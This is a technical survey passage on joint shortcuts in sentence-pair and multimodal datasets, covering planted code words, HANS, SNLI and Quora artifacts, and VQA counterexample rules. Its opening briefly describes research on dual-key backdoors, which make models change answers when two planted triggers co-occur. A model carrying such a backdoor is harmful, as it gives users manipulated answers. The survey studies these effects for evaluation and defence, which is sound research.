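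This control is essential when two cues together have a fixed meaning. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) studied models meant to change their answer only if the image and the question each contained a certain cue. When the altered training examples always had both cues, the models generally learned to react to just one, usually the one in the question. Adding examples with only one cue and an unchanged answer corrected this. The modular code is less vulnerable to this problem because no single code word predicts a label.

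**Competing single-part cues.** Some experiments need a known mixture of joint and separate signals. *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?* (2026) generates labels with a parameter α. At α = 0, two binary features affect the label separately, and at α = 1 only their XOR matters. *MotherTree* (2026), a paper on training decision trees, adds distractors to an XOR of several bits. Each distractor is a noisy copy of the label that is right with a set probability, so the builder controls how well this easier cue predicts the label.

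### Test sets that separate the code from the task

A test set drawn the same way as the training set contains the same code, so a high score on it could come from doing the task or from using the code. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in benchmarks for AI agents, where holding out some tasks does not expose a shortcut that all the tasks share. The builder therefore needs several test sets. The table shows the expected accuracy of three imaginary models, assuming three labels, q = 0.3, and 90% accuracy from doing the task properly.

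| Test examples | Uses the code, otherwise guesses | Does the task, ignores the code | Uses the code if present, otherwise does the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed as in training | 53.3% | 90% | 93% |
| All marked, code correct | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Unmarked | 33.3% | 90% | 90% |
| All marked, code words random | 33.3% | 90% | 33.3% |
| All marked, code contradicts meaning | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The first row barely distinguishes the last two models. A model can also score well overall without ever learning the code. In *SynIB*, Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data in which only a few examples required an XOR of both parts. It scored 94.4% overall but only 50.1%, or chance, on those examples. Marked examples therefore need a separate score.

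Unmarked examples show whether the model can do the task without a code. High accuracy on them rules out a model that has learned only the code, as in the first column. Bastings and colleagues report that their shortcut-trained models averaged over 99.9% on the synthetic test sets and lost at most 0.6 points on average on the original ones, so the models had learned both the code and the task. Unmarked examples cannot identify the model in the last column, though, because it does the task whenever the code is missing.

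Conflict examples, in which the code points to one label and the sentences to another, show whether a high score comes from the code or the sentences. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) uses this kind of test for cues that a language model picks up from the examples in its prompt. It adds the cue to test items whose true label differs from the one the cue points to. With three labels, conflict examples also show what kind of error a model makes. If the code points to "neutral" and the true label is "entailment", a model that uses the code answers "neutral", while one that is only confused by strange tokens should sometimes answer "contradiction". The share of answers that match the code is therefore more informative than the drop in accuracy.

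*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), which studies models that take both images and sound, takes two examples with the same question and different answers, and combines each image with each audio clip. This gives two matched and two mismatched pairs. Every image and every clip occurs once in a matched pair and once in a mismatched pair, so neither part alone can reveal whether a pair is in conflict. Removing one input is no substitute for a mismatched pair because, as the paper points out, a missing input does not contradict the other one.

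*ReSi* tests models on sentences with random tokens and regular labels. The tokens are still there but no longer carry information, so their absence cannot explain a lower score. A second model, trained on the same data without code words, should also be run on all the marked tests. If its accuracy falls too, the unfamiliar tokens are disrupting the input, and the drop is not evidence of a learned shortcut.

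### Limits of planted codes

Planted codes prove that partial-input baselines can miss a shortcut that reveals every label, but they cannot show how often this happens in real datasets, where exact balance is rare.

The amount of information also doesn't show that a network will learn the pattern. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that encrypting a text leaves its mutual information with the label unchanged but makes the label much harder for a model to predict. The 1.58 bits in the code words are what an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. Code words are probably easier to find than most natural patterns, because each is a single token that always has the same form, and the builder can make the pattern hold in every example. Gururangan and colleagues found that even the words in SNLI hypotheses that best predict the label are not very frequent, and that workers had many different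 habits. Missing a planted code therefore means failing an easy test, but a detection method that finds one may still miss a natural pattern spread over hundreds of weak word pairs.

Bastings and colleagues warn that findings from fully synthetic data may not hold for real datasets, so they mixed synthetic and real data. Another way to make the data more natural is to build the joint pattern from real features. Kontras and colleagues took videos of actors expressing emotions, replaced the sound in some of them with a clip expressing a contradictory emotion, and labeled the result "ironic". However, detecting that mismatch is the task itself, whereas code words are useful because nobody could mistake them for part of the task. Testing whether unmodified data contain joint shortcuts takes a different kind of experiment, such as the one in which Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model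 one extra word from the premise.

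## Joint shortcuts in sentence-pair datasets

### One extra word from the premise

Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on three versions of SNLI. It reached 88.28% accuracy with both sentences, 70.10% with the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% with the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise.

The hypothesis-only model gets 29.9% of the test examples wrong, and adding the noun raises accuracy by 4.5 points. Feng and colleagues divide 4.5 by 29.9 to claim that the extra word solves 15% of the "hard" examples. They define hard examples as those their own hypothesis-only model got wrong, which are not the same as the hard examples Gururangan and colleagues published. The 15% is a net figure, since the noun may also have caused new mistakes. The full model is 18 points more accurate than the hypothesis-only model, and the noun closes a quarter of that gap.

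One newly solved example has the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model predicts "entailment". To find out why, Feng and colleagues looked up the training examples closest to this one in the model's internal representation. When the input was the hypothesis alone, the closest examples were pairs in which a boy cries in both sentences, all labeled entailment. With "camera" added, the closest were all contradictions, and in two of them a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis.

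So "camera" seems to work as a sign that someone in the photo is smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because no human would say that "The young boy is crying" contradicts "camera". But people do tend to smile at cameras, so a person who had to guess might also consider crying less likely. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys". A train in a photo of a little boy probably is a toy. Similarly, "beach" would be good evidence for "The people are outdoors". Some of the 4.5 points therefore probably come from ordinary word meanings. Asking people to label the same hypotheses with and without the noun would show how many.

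SNLI's premises are balanced across the labels, so the premise noun alone provides almost no information about the label, and nearly all the information it adds to the hypothesis is synergy. The dataset as a whole is still far from the pure case because the hypothesis alone provides so much information about the label.

### Lexical overlap

The best-known pattern across two sentences is lexical overlap, the extent to which they share words. Let p<sub>w</sub> be 1 if the premise contains the word w and 0 otherwise, and let h<sub>w</sub> be the same for the hypothesis. The number of shared words is the sum of p<sub>w</sub> × h<sub>w</sub> over all words. Each term multiplies a feature of one sentence by a feature of the other, so an additive model cannot compute the sum.

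A small dataset shows the link to XOR. Suppose the premises are "The doctor danced" and "The actor ran", the hypotheses are the same two sentences, and all four pairs are equally common. The two matching pairs overlap completely and are entailments, while the other two share only "the" and are not. Each premise and each hypothesis occurs equally often with each label, so neither alone helps predict the label, but word overlap determines it in every pair.

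In real data the link is weaker. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, examined a sample of MNLI with equal numbers of each label. Among pairs in which more than half of the shorter sentence's words also occurred in the other sentence, 54% were entailments, compared with 33% overall. Of all entailments, 39% had this much overlap. These figures imply that this overlap carries about 0.04 bits of information about whether a pair is an entailment, far less than the half a bit or more that BERT can extract from SNLI hypotheses. The hypothesis's length alone may carry some of those 0.04 bits.

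Chomphooyod and colleagues tried an overlap rule on SEA-NLI, and it scored 57% before they filtered the data. Filtering weakened the rule substantially only in the hard part of the dataset.

Some features depend on both sentences but not on an interaction between them. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) defines a frequency bias as how common the hypothesis's verbs are in general usage minus how common the premise's verbs are. An additive model can use this difference directly because each sentence contributes one number. Ravuru and Srivastava found that a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as its premise is neutral in 60% of cases. An additive model can use this rule too, because the ratio of the lengths becomes a difference on a logarithmic scale.

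### The HANS test set

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked whether models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The MNLI training set has 2,158 examples that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and learn a second joint rule for these cases, that a negation missing from the hypothesis means contradiction.

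To test this, McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The result is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a counterexample set. The premise always contains every word of the hypothesis, but the hypothesis follows from it in only half of the pairs. HANS covers the general overlap rule and two narrower versions of it:

| Rule for answering "entailment" | Example where it fails | MNLI examples for / against | BERT when the rule is right | BERT when it is wrong |
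|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: all words come from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: the words are an unbroken stretch of the premise | The judges heard the actors resigned. → The judges heard the actors. | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: the words form a complete unit in the premise's grammar | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

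McCoy and colleagues left out hypotheses such as "The book read the student", which a model could reject as implausible without the premise. They also used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI, so that a model could not fail just because it had never seen the verb used that way. HANS has two labels, and both "neutral" and "contradiction" answers count as non-entailment.

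BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it nearly always gave the answer the overlap rules predict, whether or not that answer was correct. It got none of the subject-object swaps right, such as the example with the doctors and the lawyer in the table. Three older models got between 1% and 11% of the counterexamples right. A model that guessed because it couldn't process the sentences would have scored about 50% on both halves of HANS, so the lopsided errors are strong evidence that the models follow the overlap rules. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

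BERT could learn the distinction from other data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to the training set, about 8% of its original size, and BERT scored 100% on all six parts. Its accuracy on MNLI barely changed. Some of this gain came from memorizing templates. When they withheld passive sentences whose hypothesis doesn't follow ("The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers"), BERT labeled all of these as entailments. When they withheld the passives whose hypothesis does follow, BERT rejected all of those. It had apparently learned to give every passive premise the only label that passives still had in the training data. Some of the improvement did carry over to a separate set of short comparisons with full overlap, where the extra training raised accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73%. On longer comparisons it rose only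 from 26% to 33%.

Researchers still use HANS to test language models. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% without examples in its prompt and up to 73.2% with them, while the much smaller GPT-2 never did much better than chance. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%, but it is a small model, so its score is poor evidence about larger ones. An overall score near 50% is ambiguous, because a model that always answers "entailment" and a model that guesses both get about 50%. Telling them apart requires separate scores for the entailment and non-entailment halves of the dataset. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) examines the halves separately and finds that its training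 method improves LLaMA and Qwen models mainly on the non-entailments.

A correlation between overlap and accuracy is weaker evidence. According to *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), language models tend to do worse on inference involving metaphors when the two sentences share less text. But pairs with less overlap also tend to be longer, and a metaphor that shares few words with its paraphrase may just be harder to understand.

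### Aligned words and phrases

McCoy and colleagues had to suspect the overlap rule before they could test it. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, search for patterns automatically. They use a synchronous grammar, which generates both sentences of a pair from a single tree. Each leaf of the tree holds one word for each sentence. The leaf man/woman puts "woman" in the hypothesis where the premise has "man", and a leaf with one side empty adds or drops a word. The method has four steps:

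1. Fit a grammar to 65,000 SNLI pairs without their labels, so that the pairs become as probable as possible.
2. Find the most probable tree for each pair.
3. Treat each complete subtree, such as man/woman, as a yes/no feature and estimate its mutual information with the label.
4. Group the most informative subtrees by the grammar symbol at the top and by the label they usually occur with.

The grouping makes the output readable because each symbol tends to produce one type of word pair. For instance, one symbol always produces two verbs. Pairs such as walk/walking are more common in entailments, and pairs such as stand/sits are more common in contradictions.

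The method is slow because its computing time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies the time by 64. Friedman and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose two lengths multiply to less than 225, such as 14 words and 16 words. These pairs make up about 80% of SNLI and 70% of Quora Question Pairs. A single tree is also a poor fit for two sentences with very different structures.

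The strongest patterns in SNLI replace a word with its opposite. A subject swap such as man/woman or dog/cat occurs in 1,235 training pairs, and 91.1% of them are contradictions. Friedman and colleagues also counted pairs under two looser criteria. The first required one word anywhere in the premise and its counterpart anywhere in the hypothesis, and the second required only the hypothesis word. The table shows the share of matching pairs with the pattern's usual label, calculated from their counts. For comparison, each label makes up a third of the data.

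| Pattern | Usual label | Aligned words | Both words, anywhere | Hypothesis word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite subject (man/woman) | Contradiction | 91% | 66% | 36% |
| Opposite verb (standing/sitting) | Contradiction | 93% | 84% | 46% |
| Opposite adjective (black/white) | Contradiction | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Same verb (walking/walking) | Entailment | 68% | 51% | 39% |
| Broader subject (a man/a person) | Entailment | 46% | 46% | 43% |

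Of the patterns found in real sentence pairs, the subject swap is the closest to a pure joint shortcut. The hypothesis word alone is barely better than chance, and the premise word should be no better, given SNLI's balanced premises. However, the 36% is an average over many words, and a few of them could be more predictive. The broader-subject pattern, by contrast, is almost entirely visible in the hypothesis. The subject swap is also rare, affecting 1.9% of the training pairs and providing about 0.02 bits per example averaged over the whole set.

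In Quora Question Pairs, the most informative patterns include topics that occur in both questions, such as Donald Trump or New Year's resolutions. Pairs that share such a topic are paraphrases 83% of the time, but the rate is already 75% when only the second question is checked for the topic.

Friedman and colleagues then checked whether models do worse when a pattern points to the wrong label. For opposite verbs, BERT got 99.4% of the supporting examples right and 55.6% of the counterexamples. RoBERTa got 98.8% and 66.7%. The counterexample scores probably come from very few cases. The training set has only 50 counterexamples for opposite verbs, and the validation set is a quarter of its size, so 55.6% may well be 5 out of 9. The counterexamples could also be hard for other reasons, since a pair with "standing" and "sitting" that isn't a contradiction probably describes two people.

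Edited examples are better evidence because they change only one thing. For the premise "Two black dogs splash around on the beach", Friedman and colleagues changed "a ball" in the hypothesis to "a white ball". The color of the ball has nothing to do with the color of the dogs, so the pair should be neutral. BERT predicted "contradiction" for 71.1% of 281 such examples, all of which it had classified correctly before the edit. Most examples may have had several edited versions, and a wrong prediction on any of them counted as an error, so the rate for a single edit could be lower. Adding an unrelated adjective instead, such as "wet", would show how much of the effect is due to the opposite color. Two training methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts only reduced the error rate to 69.7% and 68.7%.

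It is debatable whether man/woman is a shortcut, since recognizing opposites is part of inference. But a model that predicts contradiction because one sentence mentions black dogs and the other a white ball is clearly wrong.

### Patterns proposed by a language model

Ravuru and Srivastava replaced the grammar with GPT-4o, a language model. It read batches of unlabeled MNLI pairs and proposed surface patterns as short Python expressions that can be run on any pair. Removing duplicates and faulty code reduced 625 proposals to 172. They tested these for links with the labels on part of a 5,000-pair sample, kept those that held up on the rest, and selected the ten highest-scoring patterns. Nine of the ten use both sentences, so the older, simpler method of ranking single words by their link to the label could not have expressed them.

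Not all nine are meaningfully joint. One requires "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, but so many premises contain one of those four words that most of the information probably comes from the hypothesis.

Another shortcut is an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". Of the pairs where it is true, 73% are contradictions. But this XOR is far from balanced, because these words are rare. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of containing one, the XOR would be true for 95% of the hypotheses containing one of these words. A hypothesis-only model could then identify half of the pairs where the XOR is true, and a premise-only model could identify the other half.

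To test whether trained models use the patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite pairs so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. A second language model checked the rewrites, and a human reviewer agreed that 45 of 50 sampled pairs had kept their label. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap lowered BERT's probability for "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, and removing the XOR pattern lowered its probability for "contradiction" by 8.6 points. These figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect, because one rewrite often removed several patterns at once.

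The pattern that neither model seemed to use had the strongest link to its label. Of the pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, 83% are contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a model does not necessarily rely on a strong correlation in the data. They are right in general, but this example is weak because they had only 27 usable pairs, and BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points on average, more than it did for two of the patterns that passed.

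They also used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models with more weight on counterexamples. The best method raised BERT's overall score on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained four points.

### Labels predicted without reading the questions

A joint shortcut can also come from the way people selected the pairs. In Quora Question Pairs, many questions occur in more than one pair. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, treated the dataset as a network in which each question is a point and each pair is a line. They ignored the text and kept three numbers for each pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions are paired with both. For example, if question 1 is paired with questions 2, 3 and 5, and question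 2 with questions 1, 3, 4 and 6, then questions 1 and 2 share one partner, question 3.

The number of shared partners alone predicted whether two questions were duplicates with 79.66% accuracy, on a test set where guessing gives 50%. A classifier based on word overlap, length and similar text features scored 68.20%. An LSTM neural network given the text of both questions scored 82.58%, less than three points above the number of shared partners alone.

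| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the first question | 65.90% |
| Frequency of the second question | 69.84% |
| Both frequencies | 74.75% |
| Number of shared partners | 79.66% |
| All three | 79.63% |

This is a mixture of single-part and joint information. Each question's frequency alone predicts fairly well whether a pair is a duplicate, and the number of shared partners adds about ten points to what the better of the two frequencies achieves. The frequencies are also informative in combination, since two frequent questions tend to be duplicates, while a frequent and a rare one tend not to be.

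The likely cause is how Quora balanced the dataset. The first sample contained far too many duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicate pairs, some of them "related questions" on similar topics. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the added questions occur only a few times, which would explain the frequencies and probably the shared partners too. Several versions of a popular question, all paired with one another, have many partners in common, whereas a related question that appears in only one pair shares no partners with the other question in that pair.

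Other datasets have the problem to different degrees. Classifying by the three numbers gave 78.24% accuracy on a fake-news dataset from ByteDance, where always guessing the most common label gives 68.59%. More elaborate features of the network raised accuracy to 85.73%, less than a point below an LSTM that read the text. On SNLI, the three numbers reached 36.6%, against 33.7% for the most common label. Some SNLI workers reused the same hypothesis for many premises, and the more often a hypothesis occurs, the more likely it is to be an entailment. The three numbers did not help on MultiNLI.

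A model that reads one pair at a time cannot count the partners two questions share, but it might learn what frequently used questions look like. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each of 517,970 questions from the Quora training set with itself and running an LSTM trained on the Quora data on these pairs. Every pair is a duplicate, so a model that had learned the task should give them all about the same high score. But the LSTM gave lower scores to questions that occurred only once in the dataset, and it classified only 89.46% of the pairs correctly.

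The test has two limits. The questions come from the training set, so the model may have memorized individual questions instead of learning a general pattern. When both questions are the same, all three numbers are equal, so the test cannot distinguish the joint pattern from the frequency of a single question.

**Reweighting the data.** Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They imagine a neutral collection of pairs in which the three numbers say nothing about the label. For each pair, the people building the dataset decide from these numbers alone whether they want a duplicate or a non-duplicate, and they discard the pair if its label doesn't match. The remedy reverses this selection:

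1. Train classifiers to predict the label from the three numbers, and get each pair's prediction from a classifier that did not train on that pair.
2. Convert the prediction into the probability that the selection favored the pair's actual label. If half of the neutral collection are duplicates, this is simply the predicted probability of that label.
3. Give the pair a weight of 1 divided by that probability.
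4. Use the weights in both training and testing.

Suppose 90 of 100 pairs with the same three numbers are duplicates. Each duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and each non-duplicate a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Both groups then have a total weight of 100, so the numbers no longer predict the label.

Weighting the test set this way reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used only the three numbers from 79.63% to 54.40%, close to the 51.62% for always giving the same answer. The ordinary LSTM fell from 83.97% to 78.76%. An LSTM trained with the weights scored 80.11% on the weighted test set, but was a point worse than the ordinary LSTM on the unweighted one. It also got 92.62% of the identical pairs right, and its scores depended less on how often a question occurred. This supports the view that the frequencies caused the original model's errors, since rare questions would be equally unusual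 for both models.

The benefit on two other sentence-pair datasets was small. Accuracy rose from 64.95% to 66.05% on SICK and from 51.94% to 56.77% on MSRP. Both MSRP scores are below the 66.5% that a model would get by always predicting the most common label in the test set. The weights range from 0.51 to 4,953 with an average of 1, so a small error in a probability near zero can give a single pair enormous influence. Zhang and colleagues did not have every detail of how Quora chose its pairs, so they could not say how well their assumptions about the selection hold.

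## Joint shortcuts in visual question answering

Goyal and colleagues created version 2 of the VQA dataset (VQA v2) so that models would have to use the image. For each question and image, crowd workers looked through 24 similar images for one where the same question has a different answer. They found one for 78% of the questions. A question-only model trained and tested on the new data scored 43.01%, about five points less than on the original. But this balancing only targets patterns in the question. If one image shows a tennis match and its partner a baseball game, a model can still answer "What sport is this?" by detecting the racket or the bat.

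### Mining rules from words and objects

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training set for patterns of this kind. Their method has five steps:

1. Run an object detector on every image and turn each example into a set containing the question's words, the names of the detected objects and the answer. There are about 13,000 possible words, 1,600 object names and 3,000 answers. The set leaves out word order and where the objects are.
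2. Find every combination that occurs in at least about eight training examples, up to a maximum length.
3. Turn each combination that includes an answer into a rule. For example, "what", "sport", a racket and "tennis" become what + sport + racket → tennis.
4. Count the examples that match the left side of the rule (its support) and calculate the share of them that have the rule's answer (its confidence).
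5. Discard rules with less than 30% confidence. If several rules have the same left side, keep the most confident. Discard a longer rule if a shorter version with the same answer has higher confidence.

The tennis rule matches 667 training examples with a confidence of 98.05%, so it is wrong on 13 of them. In the validation set, it matches 291 examples and is wrong on three. One exception is the question "What sport field is in the background?" about a photo that contains a racket, where the correct answer is "soccer". Two models that use both the question and the image answered "tennis", and a question-only model answered "baseball".

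The rule "answer 'tennis' if the question says 'what sport' and the image shows a racket" needs both the question and the image. The question alone isn't enough, because "tennis" was the right answer to only 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" in the original VQA dataset, and "baseball" is slightly more common in VQA v2. A racket alone doesn't show what the question is about. But an additive model, which sums separate scores from the question and the image, could still apply the rule. The words "what sport" could raise the score of every sport, and the racket could raise the scores of "tennis", "tennis racket" and other related answers, so only "tennis" would get both increases. With thousands of possible answers, a pattern can therefore need both inputs without needing an interaction between them. Yes/no questions are different, because a cat in the image should raise the score of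 "yes" if the question asks about a cat, but not if it asks about a dog.

Dancette and colleagues found about 1.12 million rules. Around 50,000 use only question words, 77,000 use only objects, and a million, about 90%, use both. This count exaggerates the number of separate patterns. Two rules about giraffes that differ only in the word "these" count as two, and a longer rule passes the last filter if an irrelevant extra object raises its confidence slightly. But the rules do carry over to new data, since at least as many reach 90% confidence on the validation set as on the training set.

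Dancette and colleagues tested how well the rules predict answers together. They kept the most confident correct rule for each training example, which left 115,718 rules. All the rules that match a new example vote on its answer, weighted by confidence. This classifier scored 42.26%, compared with 24.04% for always answering "yes" and 44.12% for a question-only neural network. Some of the 42.26% comes from rules that use only the question, so the score does not measure joint shortcuts alone. Repeating the procedure without objects would show how much the objects add.

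### The VQA-CounterExamples test

Dancette and colleagues then divided the 214,354 validation examples into three groups. In 63,298 of them, which make up VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE), every matching rule gives a wrong answer. In another 147,681, which they call easy, at least one matching rule is right. The remaining 3,375 match no rule.

| Model | All examples | Counterexamples | Easy examples |
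|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 42.26% | 0% | 61.13% |
| Image only | 23.70% | 1.58% | 33.58% |
| Question only | 44.12% | 11.59% | 58.61% |
| SAN | 55.61% | 26.64% | 68.45% |
| UpDown | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 32.91% | 77.65% |
| VilBERT | 67.77% | 39.24% | 80.50% |

The last four models use both the question and the image. UpDown, which represents an image as a set of detected objects, falls from 63.52% overall to 33.91% on the counterexamples. BLOCK, which combines the same objects with the question in a more complex way, is slightly better than UpDown overall but a point worse on the counterexamples. VilBERT, which learned from captioned images before training on VQA, is the best of the four on both subsets. All of these models date from 2021 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are poor evidence about models in use today.

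Dancette and colleagues also tested seven methods for reducing UpDown's reliance on shortcuts. Researchers had developed most of them to counter question-only shortcuts, using the VQA-CP dataset, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Six of the seven raised UpDown's accuracy on VQA-CP, by 4.5 to 19.2 points. On the VQA-CE counterexamples, the seven methods changed accuracy by between −1.66 and +0.50 points. LMH+CSS, which had the biggest gain on VQA-CP, raised accuracy by 0.45 points on the counterexamples but lowered it by ten points on the full validation set.

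One reason is that these methods target a different kind of shortcut. Another is that some of them exploit the design of VQA-CP. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* that the test answers in VQA-CP are almost the reverse of the training answers, so a model can score higher by mostly answering "yes" where "no" was common in training. This doesn't help on VQA-CE, which uses the ordinary VQA v2 training set.

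### Whether the counterexamples are harder for any model

Dancette and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the models use the rules. But examples where every simple rule fails may be harder for other reasons, so even a model that uses none of the rules might do worse on them.

Most yes/no questions are in the easy subset, while most questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why" are counterexamples. This is partly because an example counts as easy if even one rule answers it correctly, and many yes/no questions probably match one rule for "yes" and another for "no". Suppose a model uses no shortcuts and gets 85% of yes/no questions and 45% of other questions right. If yes/no questions make up half of the easy subset and a tenth of the counterexamples, the model will score 65% on the easy subset and 49% on the counterexamples. The 16-point gap would come entirely from the mix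 of questions.

The question-only baseline loses 32.53 points on the counterexamples, more than UpDown's 29.61, even though it can't use any rule that involves an object. A drop of this size therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on joint shortcuts.

The object detector also makes errors. In one counterexample to a rule about skateboards, it had mistaken a scooter for a skateboard. When Dancette and colleagues repeated the analysis with human-made object labels, UpDown scored 37.77% on the new counterexamples, about four points more than with the detector's labels. Some counterexamples also have wrong or ambiguous answers, but Dancette and colleagues looked through examples and judged these to be a minority.

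The drop is thus an upper estimate of the harm from shortcuts, and probably a loose one. Comparing questions of the same type would tighten it, and testing people on both subsets, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS, would too.

Si and colleagues' dataset VQA-VS is more targeted, with nine test sets for nine kinds of shortcut. Three of these shortcuts are joint and link the answer to an object together with the question type, a keyword or both. To build the test set for question type and object, Si and colleagues grouped examples that share both, such as "what sport is" and a racket. They then took the groups with the most lopsided answers and kept only the examples with rare answers, which left 27,484. Separate test sets show more about where a model fails than a single counterexample set does. LMH, one of the methods tested on VQA-CE, improved accuracy on only some of the nine. But an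 answer that is rare for a question type and an object together is often rare for the question type alone, so a low score on a joint test set can still come from a single-part shortcut. It can also come from rare answers being harder to learn.

### Agreement between a rule and a model

For their second measure, Dancette and colleagues calculated how often a model gives each rule's answer on the validation examples that match the rule. If the model gives that answer even where it is wrong, the model may be using the rule.

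The paper lists eleven rules whose answers UpDown and VilBERT give every time the rules apply. One predicts "surfing" if the question contains "doing" and the image contains a man, a surfboard and a hand. It matches 55 examples and is wrong on seven of them. Another predicts "skateboarding" if the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It matches 31 examples and is wrong on four of them. The question-only model mostly answered "baseball" for these examples and never "skateboarding", so UpDown and VilBERT must have gotten "skateboarding" from the image.

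As with planted code words, the kind of mistake a model makes is better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in accuracy. In one counterexample, the question is about a man's clothes, which are a basketball outfit. A model that ignores the rest of the question would likely answer "skateboarding".

But the evidence is thin. When a rule gives the right answer, a model's agreement with it proves little, since a model that understands the question would give the same answer. The eleven rules match 142 validation examples in total, and their confidence figures imply that they are wrong in only 25. Nine of the rules match between three and ten examples each. Dancette and colleagues also chose the eleven rules from a huge number for their high agreement, so a few could have reached 100% by luck. UpDown and VilBERT also receive their images as detected objects, so a scooter that looks like a skateboard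 to the detector could mislead both the rule and the models. To confirm that a model uses a particular rule, one would have to change the object and see whether the answer changes.

### Recent multimodal benchmarks

Current models learn from huge general collections of images and text, and many of their benchmarks have no training set. Quirks of a particular training set therefore matter less than they did for UpDown. However, the link between rackets and tennis also exists outside VQA, so a model can still learn it from other data.

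Most recent checks still look for single-part shortcuts. *ASTERISM* (2026) examined 32,688 items from 19 benchmarks, most of them designed to test reasoning over several images. A single image was enough to answer 21.2% of the items, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 visual question answering benchmarks by replacing either the image or the question with one from another example. Only four of the benchmarks required both parts for models to beat chance. Many benchmarks designed to prevent models from answering without the image were partly answerable without the question.

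*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) presents VAD-R, a dataset for testing whether models recognize questions they cannot answer. Classifiers given only the question scored 48.22%, and those given only the image scored 47.56%. The paper concludes only that the labels are hard for these classifiers to predict. Labels that were the XOR of a question feature and an image feature would give similar scores, so these tests cannot rule out a shortcut that depends on both inputs.

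Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, tried to identify the individual questions that need both the image and the text. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. In the standard version, the probability of a right answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers, and σ turns any number into a probability.

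The test takers were 24 models that accept images and text. They answered questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMMU (college subjects), MathVista (mathematics with figures) and SEED-Bench (general image understanding). Each model saw each question in four formats: with image and text, with the image only, with the text only, and with neither. Let v be 1 if the image is present and t be 1 if the text is present, and otherwise 0. Uebayashi and colleagues split ability and difficulty into four components:

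- θ = θ<sub>base</sub> + vθ<sub>image</sub> + tθ<sub>text</sub> + vtθ<sub>cross</sub>
- b = b<sub>base</sub> − vb<sub>image</sub> − tb<sub>text</sub> − vtb<sub>cross</sub>

They call b<sub>cross</sub> the cross-modal difficulty, but because of the minus sign, it measures how much easier a question becomes when both parts are present, beyond the help from each part alone. They split a in the same way, and a second version of their model, M3IRT, treats the four components as separate dimensions.

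To test the method, Uebayashi and colleagues added bad questions made by swapping images or texts between questions. They then selected a tenth of the questions and compared the resulting ranking of models with the original benchmark's. With M3IRT, the rank correlation was 0.89 on MMMU, 0.92 on MathVista and 0.94 on SEED-Bench, compared with 0.77, 0.89 and 0.86 for random selection. The method is good at avoiding questions whose parts don't belong together. But swapping parts also destroys any joint shortcut, so the test cannot show whether the method would avoid questions that have one.

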